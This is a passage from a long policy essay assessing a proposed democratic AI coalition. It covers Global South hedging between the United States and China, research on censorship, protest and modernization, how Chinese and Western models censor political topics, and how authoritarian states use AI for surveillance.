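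As far as is known, Saudi Arabia has joined neither WAICO nor Pax Silica. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips, and in September 2026 it unveiled a platform that uses a Chinese open-weight model. Combining American hardware with Chinese software may be the most economical choice for many countries, and it doesn't require approval from either group.

### Why governments avoid choosing

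AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, has found official Chinese grants or loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. The total includes projects that only enable the use of AI. The Korea Times lists Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya among the top recipients. Four of the seven joined WAICO as founders, but Nigeria, Ghana and Bangladesh did not. Chinese money may make membership more likely, but it doesn't guarantee it.

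Chinese models are also cheap. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (short pieces of text, often parts of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1, its comparable model. Prices have changed a lot since, but anyone can still download many of the best Chinese models and pay only for the computers that run them. For a tax office or a school, a model six months behind the best American one may be good enough. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects even Japan to use cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

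Public opinion gives leaders some room to work with China. Across 25 countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI well, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Pew's 2026 results show people in middle-income countries becoming more positive about China on AI and AI regulation. These surveys can't show why a particular government, especially an autocratic one, signed an agreement, but they suggest that few leaders would lose popularity by joining WAICO.

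Most of these countries have also had little part in writing the rules for AI. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international governance initiatives, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO's founding members have had a say in that organisation from the first day, but it is worth less without the leading Western governments.

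### Objections in their own words

Writers and officials from these countries often object less to American technology than to depending on it. Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country "should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence", and that each should be able to build its own infrastructure and institutions. A country that only rents access to a model can't inspect or change it much, and loses access if the supplier or the American government withdraws it, as happened to Anthropic's customers abroad in June.

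In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that technology companies can gain control similar to what colonial powers took by force, by presenting their products as solutions to African problems. One of her examples is Facebook's plan to map where people live across most of Africa, which gave a foreign company authority over knowledge that Africans might have wanted to produce themselves. On this view, a generous offer of AI doctors and teachers could still be a loss if outsiders decide what counts as good medicine or good teaching. The argument is weaker where the alternative is no doctor at all, and Birhane's examples predate today's models.

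Others distrust the division of the world into democracies and autocracies. In March 2021 Freedom House downgraded India from free to partly free, citing pressure on journalists and discrimination against Muslims. When asked about democracy and autocracy, India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, replied "it is hypocrisy" and accused "self-appointed custodians of the world" of resenting a country that did not seek their approval. Jaishankar has an obvious interest in discrediting the rating, but part of his complaint is supported by the United States' choice of partners, since it admitted two autocracies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, to Pax Silica before India.

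China has built its appeal around these grievances. Stanciuc reports that China took a position paper to the United Nations in July, which said countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and have the right to choose their own paths in technology. China is promising governments that nobody will interfere with how they use AI, but it offers nothing to the citizens they use it on. A ruler who uses AI for repression would have to stop to join Amodei's coalition, but could join WAICO without giving anything up.

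### Dependence on China

The American reply is that Chinese offers create dependence too, and there is good evidence for this. WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai and the Chinese government holds the founding agreement. China already uses its control of critical minerals as leverage in trade disputes. Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading AI models. Countries that build on Chinese open-weight models can keep the versions they have, but Chinese companies could stop publishing new ones, and the old ones would soon fall behind.

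Accepting donated technology also carries security risks. A Chinese state company built the African Union's headquarters as a gift from Beijing. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's computers had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China called the report absurd, and African Union officials publicly denied it. The dispute shows how hard it is for an organisation to prove what a donor's equipment is doing, and it would be at least as hard with an AI model.

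This reply is a good argument against relying on China alone, but it gives a government worried about both suppliers even more reason to hedge. If the government has American chips, Chinese models and some engineers who understand them, neither supplier can harm it as much. But hedging still depends on both countries allowing it. Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment make this point even about rich countries such as Britain and Germany, whose access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

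### Whether China is becoming isolated

In step 5 of the entente strategy, China gives in because it finds itself isolated and outmatched. At the launch of Pax Silica, the State Department said that it did not mean to isolate any country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). But Jacob Helberg, who designed the initiative, told reporters that the strategy was to create an advantage "so steep, so insurmountable" that no adversary could scale it, quoted in Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026).

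By early December 2026 there was little sign that China was isolated. It had founded an organisation with more members than Pax Silica, and its models were popular in countries that also bought American chips. It had lost access to advanced chips, but because of the export controls in step 2, not because of anything the coalition offered other countries in step 4. Isolating China would be difficult in any case, because it refines about 80% of the world's rare earths and the coalition's industries need them.

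The best counterevidence is that WAICO has attracted no G7 or EU member, and that India chose only Pax Silica. These countries can supply far more money, research and equipment than most of WAICO's members, so the American-led coalition may not need the rest to stay ahead. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that Beijing has to court third countries because Washington already has a powerful network of allies. But those allies sided with the United States before Pax Silica existed, and India turned against Chinese technology in 2020. The American offer has not yet won over any country that was not already moving away from China.

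China also does not seem to be preparing to accept the coalition's bargain. After the San Francisco Declaration, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming "closed, exclusive groupings". That position suits Kazakhstan and Indonesia, which want to keep working with both sides.

Hedging could become harder if the United States enforced the rule in its draft letter, especially if its models and chips were further ahead. Kazakhstan would be the first test. It needs American chips for the Ekibastuz data centre and would need new ones every few years, so it might well leave WAICO to keep getting them. But it would lose little by leaving, because WAICO has not yet given it much beyond a voice. It could still trade with China, accept Chinese investment and download Chinese models.

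## Whether free information, AI help for dissidents and prosperity weaken autocracies

Step 6 of the entente strategy tries to influence people in autocracies directly, so it doesn't need their rulers' consent. Amodei thinks that if democracies control the most powerful AI, three things could gradually favour democracy everywhere. People in autocracies would get information their governments can't censor. Dissidents would get expert AI advice on how to undermine a regime. AI would also make people healthier, richer and better educated, which he thinks makes them want more freedom. He calls the historical link between development and democracy "very loose", and the evidence for the other two mechanisms is also mixed.

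### Uncensored information

China blocks many foreign news sites with a filtering system called the Great Firewall. People can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a computer abroad. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) randomly offered some of 1,800 university students in Beijing a free VPN for 18 months and recorded which foreign sites the students visited.

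Nearly half of the students who got only the tool for bypassing censorship never used it, and fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre. Other students got the tool along with four months of newsletters about foreign sites and news quizzes with small cash prizes. Their time on the Chinese edition of the New York Times rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. About 23% of these newly exposed students later paid for access themselves. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of the news and that fear had probably not kept them away from it.

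Reading uncensored news lowered students' trust in the Chinese government by 21% relative to unexposed students and made them 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but it did not make them more likely to protest. A government can tolerate critics who leave, and may even prefer that they do.

The news also spread slowly. A student was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about a censored event if a roommate who read foreign sites knew about it. From these figures, Chen and Yang calculated that the firewall would survive even if far more students had free access. But if every student also got the same encouragement, enough would seek out the news to inform the whole student population.

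A foreign AI assistant might unintentionally encourage people to get round censorship, because they have everyday reasons to use one. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, and the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts showed in 2018 that many users who got round the block to keep using it then visited other blocked sites for the first time. A foreign AI could have the same effect if it were much better than Chinese chatbots, which are already good enough for homework and office work.

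Evidence from other countries suggests that uncensored information lowers confidence in governments, including good ones. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020) combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with maps of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web browsing. Between 2008 and 2017, the average region's gain in 3G coverage lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from 51%. The effect disappeared where the government censored the internet, and was stronger where it controlled newspapers and television but left the internet open. This supports Amodei's condition that authoritarians must be unable to censor the information, although a 2.5-point fall in confidence over a decade is far from a revolution.

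The same networks also reduced the vote for governing parties in Europe's democracies, by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Populists gained votes, but other opposition parties did not. The least corrupt governments, such as Denmark's, became more popular. Free information seems to reduce support for governments whose corruption it exposes, so it threatens badly run governments in democracies and dictatorships alike. Democracies are also more vulnerable because they don't block it.

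### Common knowledge and the crowd in the square

Amodei's second mechanism starts from the idea that a repressive government survives by denying its people common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Most people may despise the ruler but believe their neighbours are loyal. Nobody acts, which seems to confirm that belief.

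Srđa Popović, whom Amodei wants an AI to imitate, was good at breaking this kind of silence. He was a leader of Otpor, the Serbian student movement that helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in 2000. In one stunt, activists left a barrel painted with Milošević's face on a Belgrade shopping street, with a bat and a slot for coins. Passers-by queued to hit it, and everyone on the street could see how many others enjoyed doing so. The police had nobody obvious to arrest, so they took away the barrel.

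*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) shows how much a crowd's behavior can depend on one person. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join in before he or she does. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with one rioter because nobody is willing to be the second. The two crowds are almost identical. The same reasoning applies to protests, so a country can look calm even when a small change in one person's willingness to join would set off an uprising.

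An AI service could help the second crowd in two ways. It could persuade one of the two people with threshold 2 to go once one other person has gone, which restores the whole chain. Or it could collect pledges in secret. If everyone tells the service, "I will go if enough others go," it can work out that everyone's condition is met if all 100 turn up. It can then tell them all at the same moment, so nobody has to wait for others to go first.

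The table adds two cases. In one, the police arrest the person with threshold 0 in advance. In the other, the risk of arrest raises everyone's threshold by one.

| The crowd | Joiners when people watch each other | Joiners when a trusted service matches pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0 to 99 | 100 | 100 |
| The 1 replaced by a 2 | 1 | 100 |
| First crowd, with the person at 0 arrested | 0 | 0 |
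| First crowd, with every threshold one higher | 0 | 0 |

Matching pledges fails in the last two rows because there are too few other people to meet the most cautious person's threshold. Without the instigator, the person with threshold 99 has only 98 others to count on and drops out. The person with threshold 98 is then one short and drops out too, and so on until nobody is left. AI can help people find out what others would do, but it can't make prison less frightening, and in Granovetter's model the fear of arrest is already part of each threshold.

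Real crowds are less finely balanced than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in thresholds, because somebody may join early on impulse. But lacking information is still different from being afraid.

An adviser "in everyone's pocket" is also poorly suited to creating common knowledge, because its conversations are private. If a chatbot tells a man in Minsk that most of his neighbours want the president gone, he still doesn't know whether they have heard the same thing or would believe it. The barrel worked because people saw one another. To create common knowledge, an AI would have to do something public, or persuade millions of people to trust its count of secret pledges while the secret police tried to add false ones.

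### What happened when protesters got new tools

Social media did help people to protest in Russia. The network VKontakte (VK) began among students at St Petersburg State University, so it took hold early in the towns where its founder's fellow students came from. *Social media and protest participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023) used this chance variation to measure VK's effect on the December 2011 protests against electoral fraud. A city with 10% more VK users was 4.6 percentage points more likely to have a protest, and 19% more people took part. VK helped people who were already angry to organise. It did not make people more hostile to the government and, if anything, raised the pro-government vote.

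The government had not expected those protests. Vladimir Putin won the presidential election three months later. By 2014 VK's founder had left the company and the country, saying he had refused to give the security services protesters' data.

Mobile phones had a similar effect in Africa, but only in hard times. Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, compared small areas across the continent between 1998 and 2012. When economic growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per head rose by 8% to 23% more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none, according to the two economists' own summary in Microeconomic Insights. Phones made no difference in good times. This complicates Amodei's argument, because his third mechanism would make autocracies more prosperous, and steady growth from AI may remove the conditions in which AI help for protesters would matter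 most.

Telling people that others will protest can even keep them at home. For *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked more than 1,200 students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join the annual democracy march and how many classmates they thought would. The day before the march, they told a random group the true number of classmates who planned to go. Students who had guessed too low became less likely to march, and those who had guessed too high became more likely to. Some students may have felt that the march didn't need them, or expected a larger march to provoke a crackdown. Cantoni and colleagues note that Hong Kong protected the right to assemble at the time and that its protests were part of a long movement. They think Granovetter's pattern may be more common in a single decisive uprising against a dictator.

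The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government succeeded in the 1990s. There were far more campaigns after 2010, but fewer than 34% of them succeeded. Chenoweth's explanations include cleverer repression and movements that use the internet to gather crowds quickly without building an organisation that can negotiate or call strikes. An AI version of Popović might teach these movements the patience they lack. But his organisation, CANVAS, has been training activists in dozens of countries for two decades, so good advice was already available when success became rarer.

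### How persuasive AI is

An AI could still argue with each person individually, which a training manual can't do. The strongest evidence that AI does this well comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems beat world-championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the humans chose their issues, practised for hours and could win £1,000. AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as the canvassers did. Its advantage was the amount of information it could produce quickly. When the experimenters limited it to human speed and length, coached experts could match it.

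People also resist a chatbot less than a human opponent because they see it as less biased, according to a review of the research in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026). In an experiment in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), a chatbot was equally persuasive whether participants were told it came from a new American company or a Chinese one. People in Shanghai might therefore listen to American AI, but people in Nairobi might listen just as readily to a Chinese model.

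Convinced supporters of a regime would be the hardest to persuade. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a smaller experiment with 336 people, found that chatbots shifted moderates but that people with extreme views could become more entrenched. None of these experiments involved people who risked prison for changing their minds. They also measured only what people thought after a conversation, and the students in Beijing changed their minds but did not protest. Persuasion may be more useful to a government, which needs only acquiescence, than to its opponents, who need people to act.

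### The internet freedom agenda

The American government has tried something like Amodei's plan before. In a January 2010 speech on internet freedom, Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, warned of a new "information curtain" and promised to support tools that let people get round censorship. The previous summer, a State Department official had asked Twitter to postpone maintenance so that Iranians protesting against a disputed election could keep using it. By 2012 the government had committed about $100 million to anti-censorship tools and to training activists.

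Haystack, a program meant to hide Iranians' web traffic, was an early favourite. Journalists celebrated its young American developer, and the US government gave him a licence to export it. Independent security experts did not examine it until September 2010, when they found flaws that could have exposed its users to the Iranian authorities. The developers withdrew it and told testers to destroy their copies.

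Other projects lasted, including Signal, an encrypted messaging app whose makers received nearly $3 million from the American-funded Open Technology Fund. WhatsApp later adopted Signal's encryption for its users, who now number in the billions. The money made private conversation safer almost everywhere, including in democracies, but it did not open up the censored countries. Iran, China and Russia have all blocked Signal, and Freedom House's 2025 report found that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row.

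American support also proved unreliable. In March 2025 the Trump administration tried to end the Open Technology Fund's grant, but withdrew the decision after the fund sued. Evgeny Morozov warned in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that open American sponsorship would lead autocrats to treat the internet as a weapon and control it more tightly. Autocrats would probably have done so anyway after the Arab uprisings of that year, which drove out four rulers. Tunisia was the only one of those countries to become a democracy, and its president dismantled much of its democratic system from 2021.

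### Does prosperity bring democracy?

Amodei's third mechanism is a version of the modernization thesis. In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset observed that richer countries were more likely to be democracies. He argued that wealth and education create a moderate middle class and make politics less desperate. Later scholars added the argument Amodei uses, that people who no longer worry about survival want to express themselves.

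Wealth and democracy are strongly correlated, but there are several possible reasons why. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi argued in 1997 that dictatorships fall at all income levels and that wealth mainly keeps existing democracies alive. No democracy in their data had collapsed at an income above about $6,000 per person, in 1985 dollars.

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared made the best-known test in *Income and Democracy* (2008). They asked whether a country becomes more democratic when its income rises faster than other countries', rather than whether rich countries are more democratic than poor ones. They gave each country its own baseline, which removes the influence of anything permanent about it, such as its colonial history. With these baselines, the effect of income across the decades after 1960 shrank by more than four-fifths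 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that events centuries ago had put some countries on a path towards both wealth and democracy, and others towards neither.

Several replies found that income does matter under certain conditions. Carles Boix (2011) extended the data back to the nineteenth century and found an effect that depended on the international order and on whether great powers were supporting friendly dictators. Daniel Treisman (2015) found that richer autocracies tend to become democratic, usually after a long-serving ruler leaves, so the effect may take ten or twenty years to appear. Matteo Cervellati and colleagues (2014) found that, among the countries in the 2008 study, higher income went with more democracy in those that had never been colonies and with less in former colonies.

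Boix's result is the most encouraging for Amodei, who also thinks the global balance of power affects what happens inside countries. The result for former colonies is the least encouraging, because they include most of sub-Saharan Africa, where he hopes for 20% growth. China doesn't fit the thesis well either. By most estimates it is now richer per head than South Korea and Taiwan were in 1987, when South Korea restored free presidential elections and Taiwan ended martial law. Treisman's finding leaves open what might happen after Xi Jinping.

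Amodei expects better mental health, well-being and education in particular to help weaken autocracies, since all three are associated with less support for authoritarian leaders. But the government that distributes the medicines can take credit for them, and under the bargain in step 5, China's rulers would be the ones who obtained the cures. In earlier periods of growth, rulers also needed educated workers and had to bargain with them. AI-driven growth may be different, because a ruler whose economy runs on AI needs those workers less.

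### Who can use the best AI today

American companies as well as foreign governments currently keep people in several autocracies from using the leading AI services, including to ask about censored subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. OpenAI cut off programmers in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. The Chinese government blocks ChatGPT and requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

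Many people get around the restrictions on American models. They use a VPN with a foreign phone number, buy a ready-made account, or pay a reseller that passes their questions to a model through its own account. These methods take money and effort, and Chen and Yang's students mostly did not make the effort even when the tool for getting past censorship was free. The methods can also be dangerous. Since September 2025, Russians have faced fines for deliberately searching for material that the state calls extremist, whether or not they use a VPN.

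Satellite internet is the closest thing available to the unblockable channels that Amodei hopes democracies will provide. During the mass protests of January 2026, Iran cut nearly the whole country off from the internet. Smuggled terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, became one of the few ways to get information out. The authorities jammed the signal in places and searched for the terminals, which people can be imprisoned for having.

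An open-weight model is harder to block, because a person can copy it onto a laptop and use it without a connection. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on about 300 topics that China censors and published the result for anyone to download. The full model is far too large for a home computer, though smaller models get better every year. The difficulty of blocking open models is a reason for democracies to publish good ones, and it conflicts with Anthropic's reasons for keeping its own models closed.

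Similarly, offering dissidents an AI service over the internet conflicts with protecting the coalition's lead. Such a service would have to let people use it anonymously, without payment records or proof of identity. Anonymity would also help companies trying to copy American models by distillation. The better American developers become at identifying their customers, the harder it is for dissidents to use their models.

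The Human Rights Foundation, an American organisation that supports dissidents, started a programme in 2025 to fund and teach the use of AI for activism. Ordinary chatbots can also explain the tactics in Popović's books, but nobody has publicly offered anything like the superhuman strategist Amodei imagines.

### Sovereignty and the danger to users

Amodei thinks it probably isn't necessary to deliver propaganda to people in autocracies, only to counter attacks and let information flow. Foreign radio stations have done something close to this for decades, and most lawyers don't think broadcasting breaks the rule against coercive interference in another state. An AI that coaches citizens in removing their government goes further, and a government could reasonably call it foreign interference. Milošević's officials called members of the Serbian protest movement Otpor foreign agents. American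 organisations had given the movement money, but it won partly because it still looked Serbian.

The coalition would also have to decide whose dissidents to help. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan belong to Pax Silica, and none of them would welcome an AI version of Popović on its citizens' phones. If Washington didn't help dissidents in partner countries, it would confirm Jaishankar's charge of hypocrisy. Governments in the Global South that already worry about depending on American AI would have a new reason to choose China's.

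Users of such a service would bear the risks. Courts in Belarus have jailed people for following opposition channels on the messaging app Telegram, and a history of conversations with an AI protest adviser would be much stronger evidence. The provider can't always promise to delete that history. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep even deleted chats for several months.

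Bad advice could also get people killed. In 1956 Radio Free Europe, which the CIA secretly funded, encouraged Hungarians rising against Soviet rule, and some broadcasts gave military advice or implied that Western help would come. It didn't, and about 2,500 Hungarians died. An AI adviser would advise thousands of groups at once, so a mistake about when the army would refuse to shoot could reach all of them on the same day. Its users would also depend on decisions in Washington, as Anthropic's customers did during the suspension of June 2026.

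## How AI strengthens authoritarian control

Both rulers and dissidents can use AI, but rulers already have police forces, telephone companies and censors working for them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that buy its surveillance technology. Governments already use AI for surveillance and censorship. They can't yet use it to replace soldiers and officials, which would strengthen their control the most.

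### Finding dissent in mass data

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people. Much of their work was listening, reading and filing, which AI makes cheaper. Facial-recognition software can search footage from thousands of cameras for one face. A language model can pick out a sarcastic complaint that a search for banned words would miss.

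The best-documented case is Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority, live. Police there used a computer platform that combined checkpoint, phone and camera records to flag people as suspicious. According to government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant detention camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. The software was crude, and when Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app, it found that the app treated using too much electricity, or often avoiding the front door, as a warning sign.

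OpenAI's reports on the misuse of its models describe some newer tools. In February 2025 the company reported on users who had asked ChatGPT to help debug a program for finding social media posts about protests in Western countries, and to help write its sales pitch. The users claimed that the program sent reports to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. It seemed to run on other companies' models. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and give early warning of "high-risk" Uyghurs' movements. The request is evidence that such a system was planned, but not that it was working.

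In China, OpenAI can see only the users who get around the rules that keep its services out of the country. Chinese police can use Chinese models instead, and no Chinese company is known to publish reports like OpenAI's, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total.

Amodei's forecast goes much further. He imagines an AI that could break into any computer system, read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. No government is known to have such a system.

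### Censoring and shaping what people read

The Chinese government leaves most censorship to companies and punishes those that do it badly. Since August 2023, an AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

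In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's model 32% and ChatGLM 10%, all of them Chinese models. No American model refused more than 2.8%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on less sensitive questions. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before China's 2023 AI rules, which may explain why it refused less, but Pan and Xu caution that they can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

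In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models' refusals depend on the country involved. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, but only 24.0% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but for a Chinese city it directed the user to official channels. American models also refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad, so some of this caution isn't unique to Chinese companies.

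The Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests about organising than requests about opinions. They refused 41.7% of requests to criticise the government, but 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of it. Political scientists had found a similar pattern in China's human censors, who often left criticism online but deleted posts that might bring people together. Protesters need help with organising most, so Chinese chatbots are poorly suited to coaching a protest movement.

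Refusals may not be the most effective form of censorship, because they show the user that something is off limits. The models that Liu and colleagues tested gave evasive or heavily qualified answers to 23% of political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found that the model rarely refused outright but often left sensitive material out of its final answer or reframed it. In the 21,708 trials reported in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), models that handle both images and text framed their answers in line with the Chinese state's position 10.9% of the time and refused 4.1% of the time. The two newest generations of Alibaba's Qwen did the most reframing.

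China's domestic censorship also affects foreign AI models, which learn from text that the Chinese state has shaped. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when the question was in Chinese. These models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, according to Fortune (Osmonbekov, 2026). American AI would therefore be a less neutral source for readers in China than Amodei's hopes for free information suggest. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures and found some censorship in Western models as well as Chinese and Russian ones, mostly suited to each company's home audience.

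AI companies have caught people using their models for propaganda. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operator who used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for several clients, and let the model decide when each account should comment, like or share. The campaigns resembled state-backed ones, but Anthropic could not confirm that any state was behind them. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT as a diary to record a campaign against critics abroad. The user described hundreds of operators using thousands of fake accounts. In one case, operators posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident in the United States.

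OpenAI has usually found that such campaigns reach few real people. They may be more effective at home, where the government also controls competing sources of information, but foreign companies can't observe whether they are.

### Predicting and preventing protest

The best evidence that AI helps an autocracy control its people comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. The researchers collected 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. They matched these episodes with the government's database of nearly three million purchasing contracts, including 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

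Police bought more facial recognition software and more cameras after unrest. In a typical prefecture (a city and the area around it), when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies), it led to a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in facial recognition purchases the next quarter. To check that unrest was the cause, Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that arose partly from the weather, which doesn't directly affect police budgets, and found an even larger effect. A year after buying the software, police forces hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

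It is harder to tell whether the software prevented unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied days when the weather made unrest more likely. In prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where police had also made a matching investment in cameras, it was about half as large. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks. This evidence is statistically weaker than the evidence on purchases, but these comparisons make other explanations less plausible.

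The companies gained as well. Two years after winning a first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many were for shops and other private customers. The company was also three times as likely to start exporting. One reason may be that police contracts come with data that companies can use to train other products. Repression and innovation helped each other in this industry, though many economists had expected repression to stifle innovation. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression.

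The study covers a period before generative AI and does not show that software can identify future protesters. That is difficult because protesters are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are about to join a protest, and a system correctly flags 99% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. The police get a list of about 101,000 names, of whom only 990 are about to protest. In Xinjiang the government accepted this kind of error and detained enormous numbers of people. Elsewhere, police would have to investigate the whole list, and AI that could do this cheaply would help them much more than slightly better predictions would.

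### Selling surveillance abroad

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) report in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that China exports far more surveillance AI than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than strong democracies to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. They found no such pattern in sales of AI from the United States. Buying from China coincides with a decline in the buyer's political institutions, but the purchases may not cause the decline, because a ruler who was already dismantling those institutions might buy surveillance AI for that reason.

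China's exports of surveillance technology mean that the Global South's choice of supplier affects freedom as well as diplomacy. They also weaken the case for the democratic coalition to share AI's benefits generously, because a government that accepts American medicines and data centres can still buy surveillance cameras from China.

### When soldiers and officials can refuse

Amodei worries most that AI could replace the people who carry out repression. He writes that today's autocracies are limited by their need for humans to carry out orders, because there are limits to how inhumane many people are willing to be, and that AI would have no such limits.

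In October 1989, security forces in the East German city of Leipzig let about 70,000 protesters march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing that May, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. A military court sent him to prison, and other commanders carried out the massacre. Refusal therefore protects people only if enough others refuse or the ruler can't replace those who do.

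The fewer people a ruler needs to carry out a crackdown, the less likely it is that someone will refuse. If a crackdown requires ten commanders, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, all ten obey 35% of the time. If it requires two, both obey 81% of the time. This is why Amodei worries about there being too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army, in democracies as well as autocracies. Machines would also protect a ruler from military coups, though he would then depend on the engineers who control them.

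Beraja and colleagues found a fall in police hiring, the closest evidence that AI is replacing the people who carry out repression. But the police also hired more desk officers, who can refuse orders too. Amodei acknowledged in January 2026 that the drones in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous. Office work is easier to automate, and an AI, which would feel no shame, could soon do much of the work of the Stasi's clerks.

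| | In use by late 2026 | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Facial recognition, police databases that flag people, searches of social media | Reading nearly all communications and listing everyone who disagrees |
| Censorship and propaganda | Chatbots that refuse or reframe, networks of fake accounts | A personal AI that reshapes someone's opinions over years |
| Force | Drones that still rely on people | Swarms that follow every citizen and need almost no soldiers |
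| Strategy | Officials who ask chatbots for drafts and plans | Advice better than any human strategist's |

AI models can also refuse requests, at least when their makers train them to. In October 2025, the user whose diary OpenAI found asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT declined, but similar attacks on her appeared online anyway. A state with its own copy of a model can retrain it to obey, so refusals restrain a company's customers more than they restrain a government like China's.

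### What still limits control

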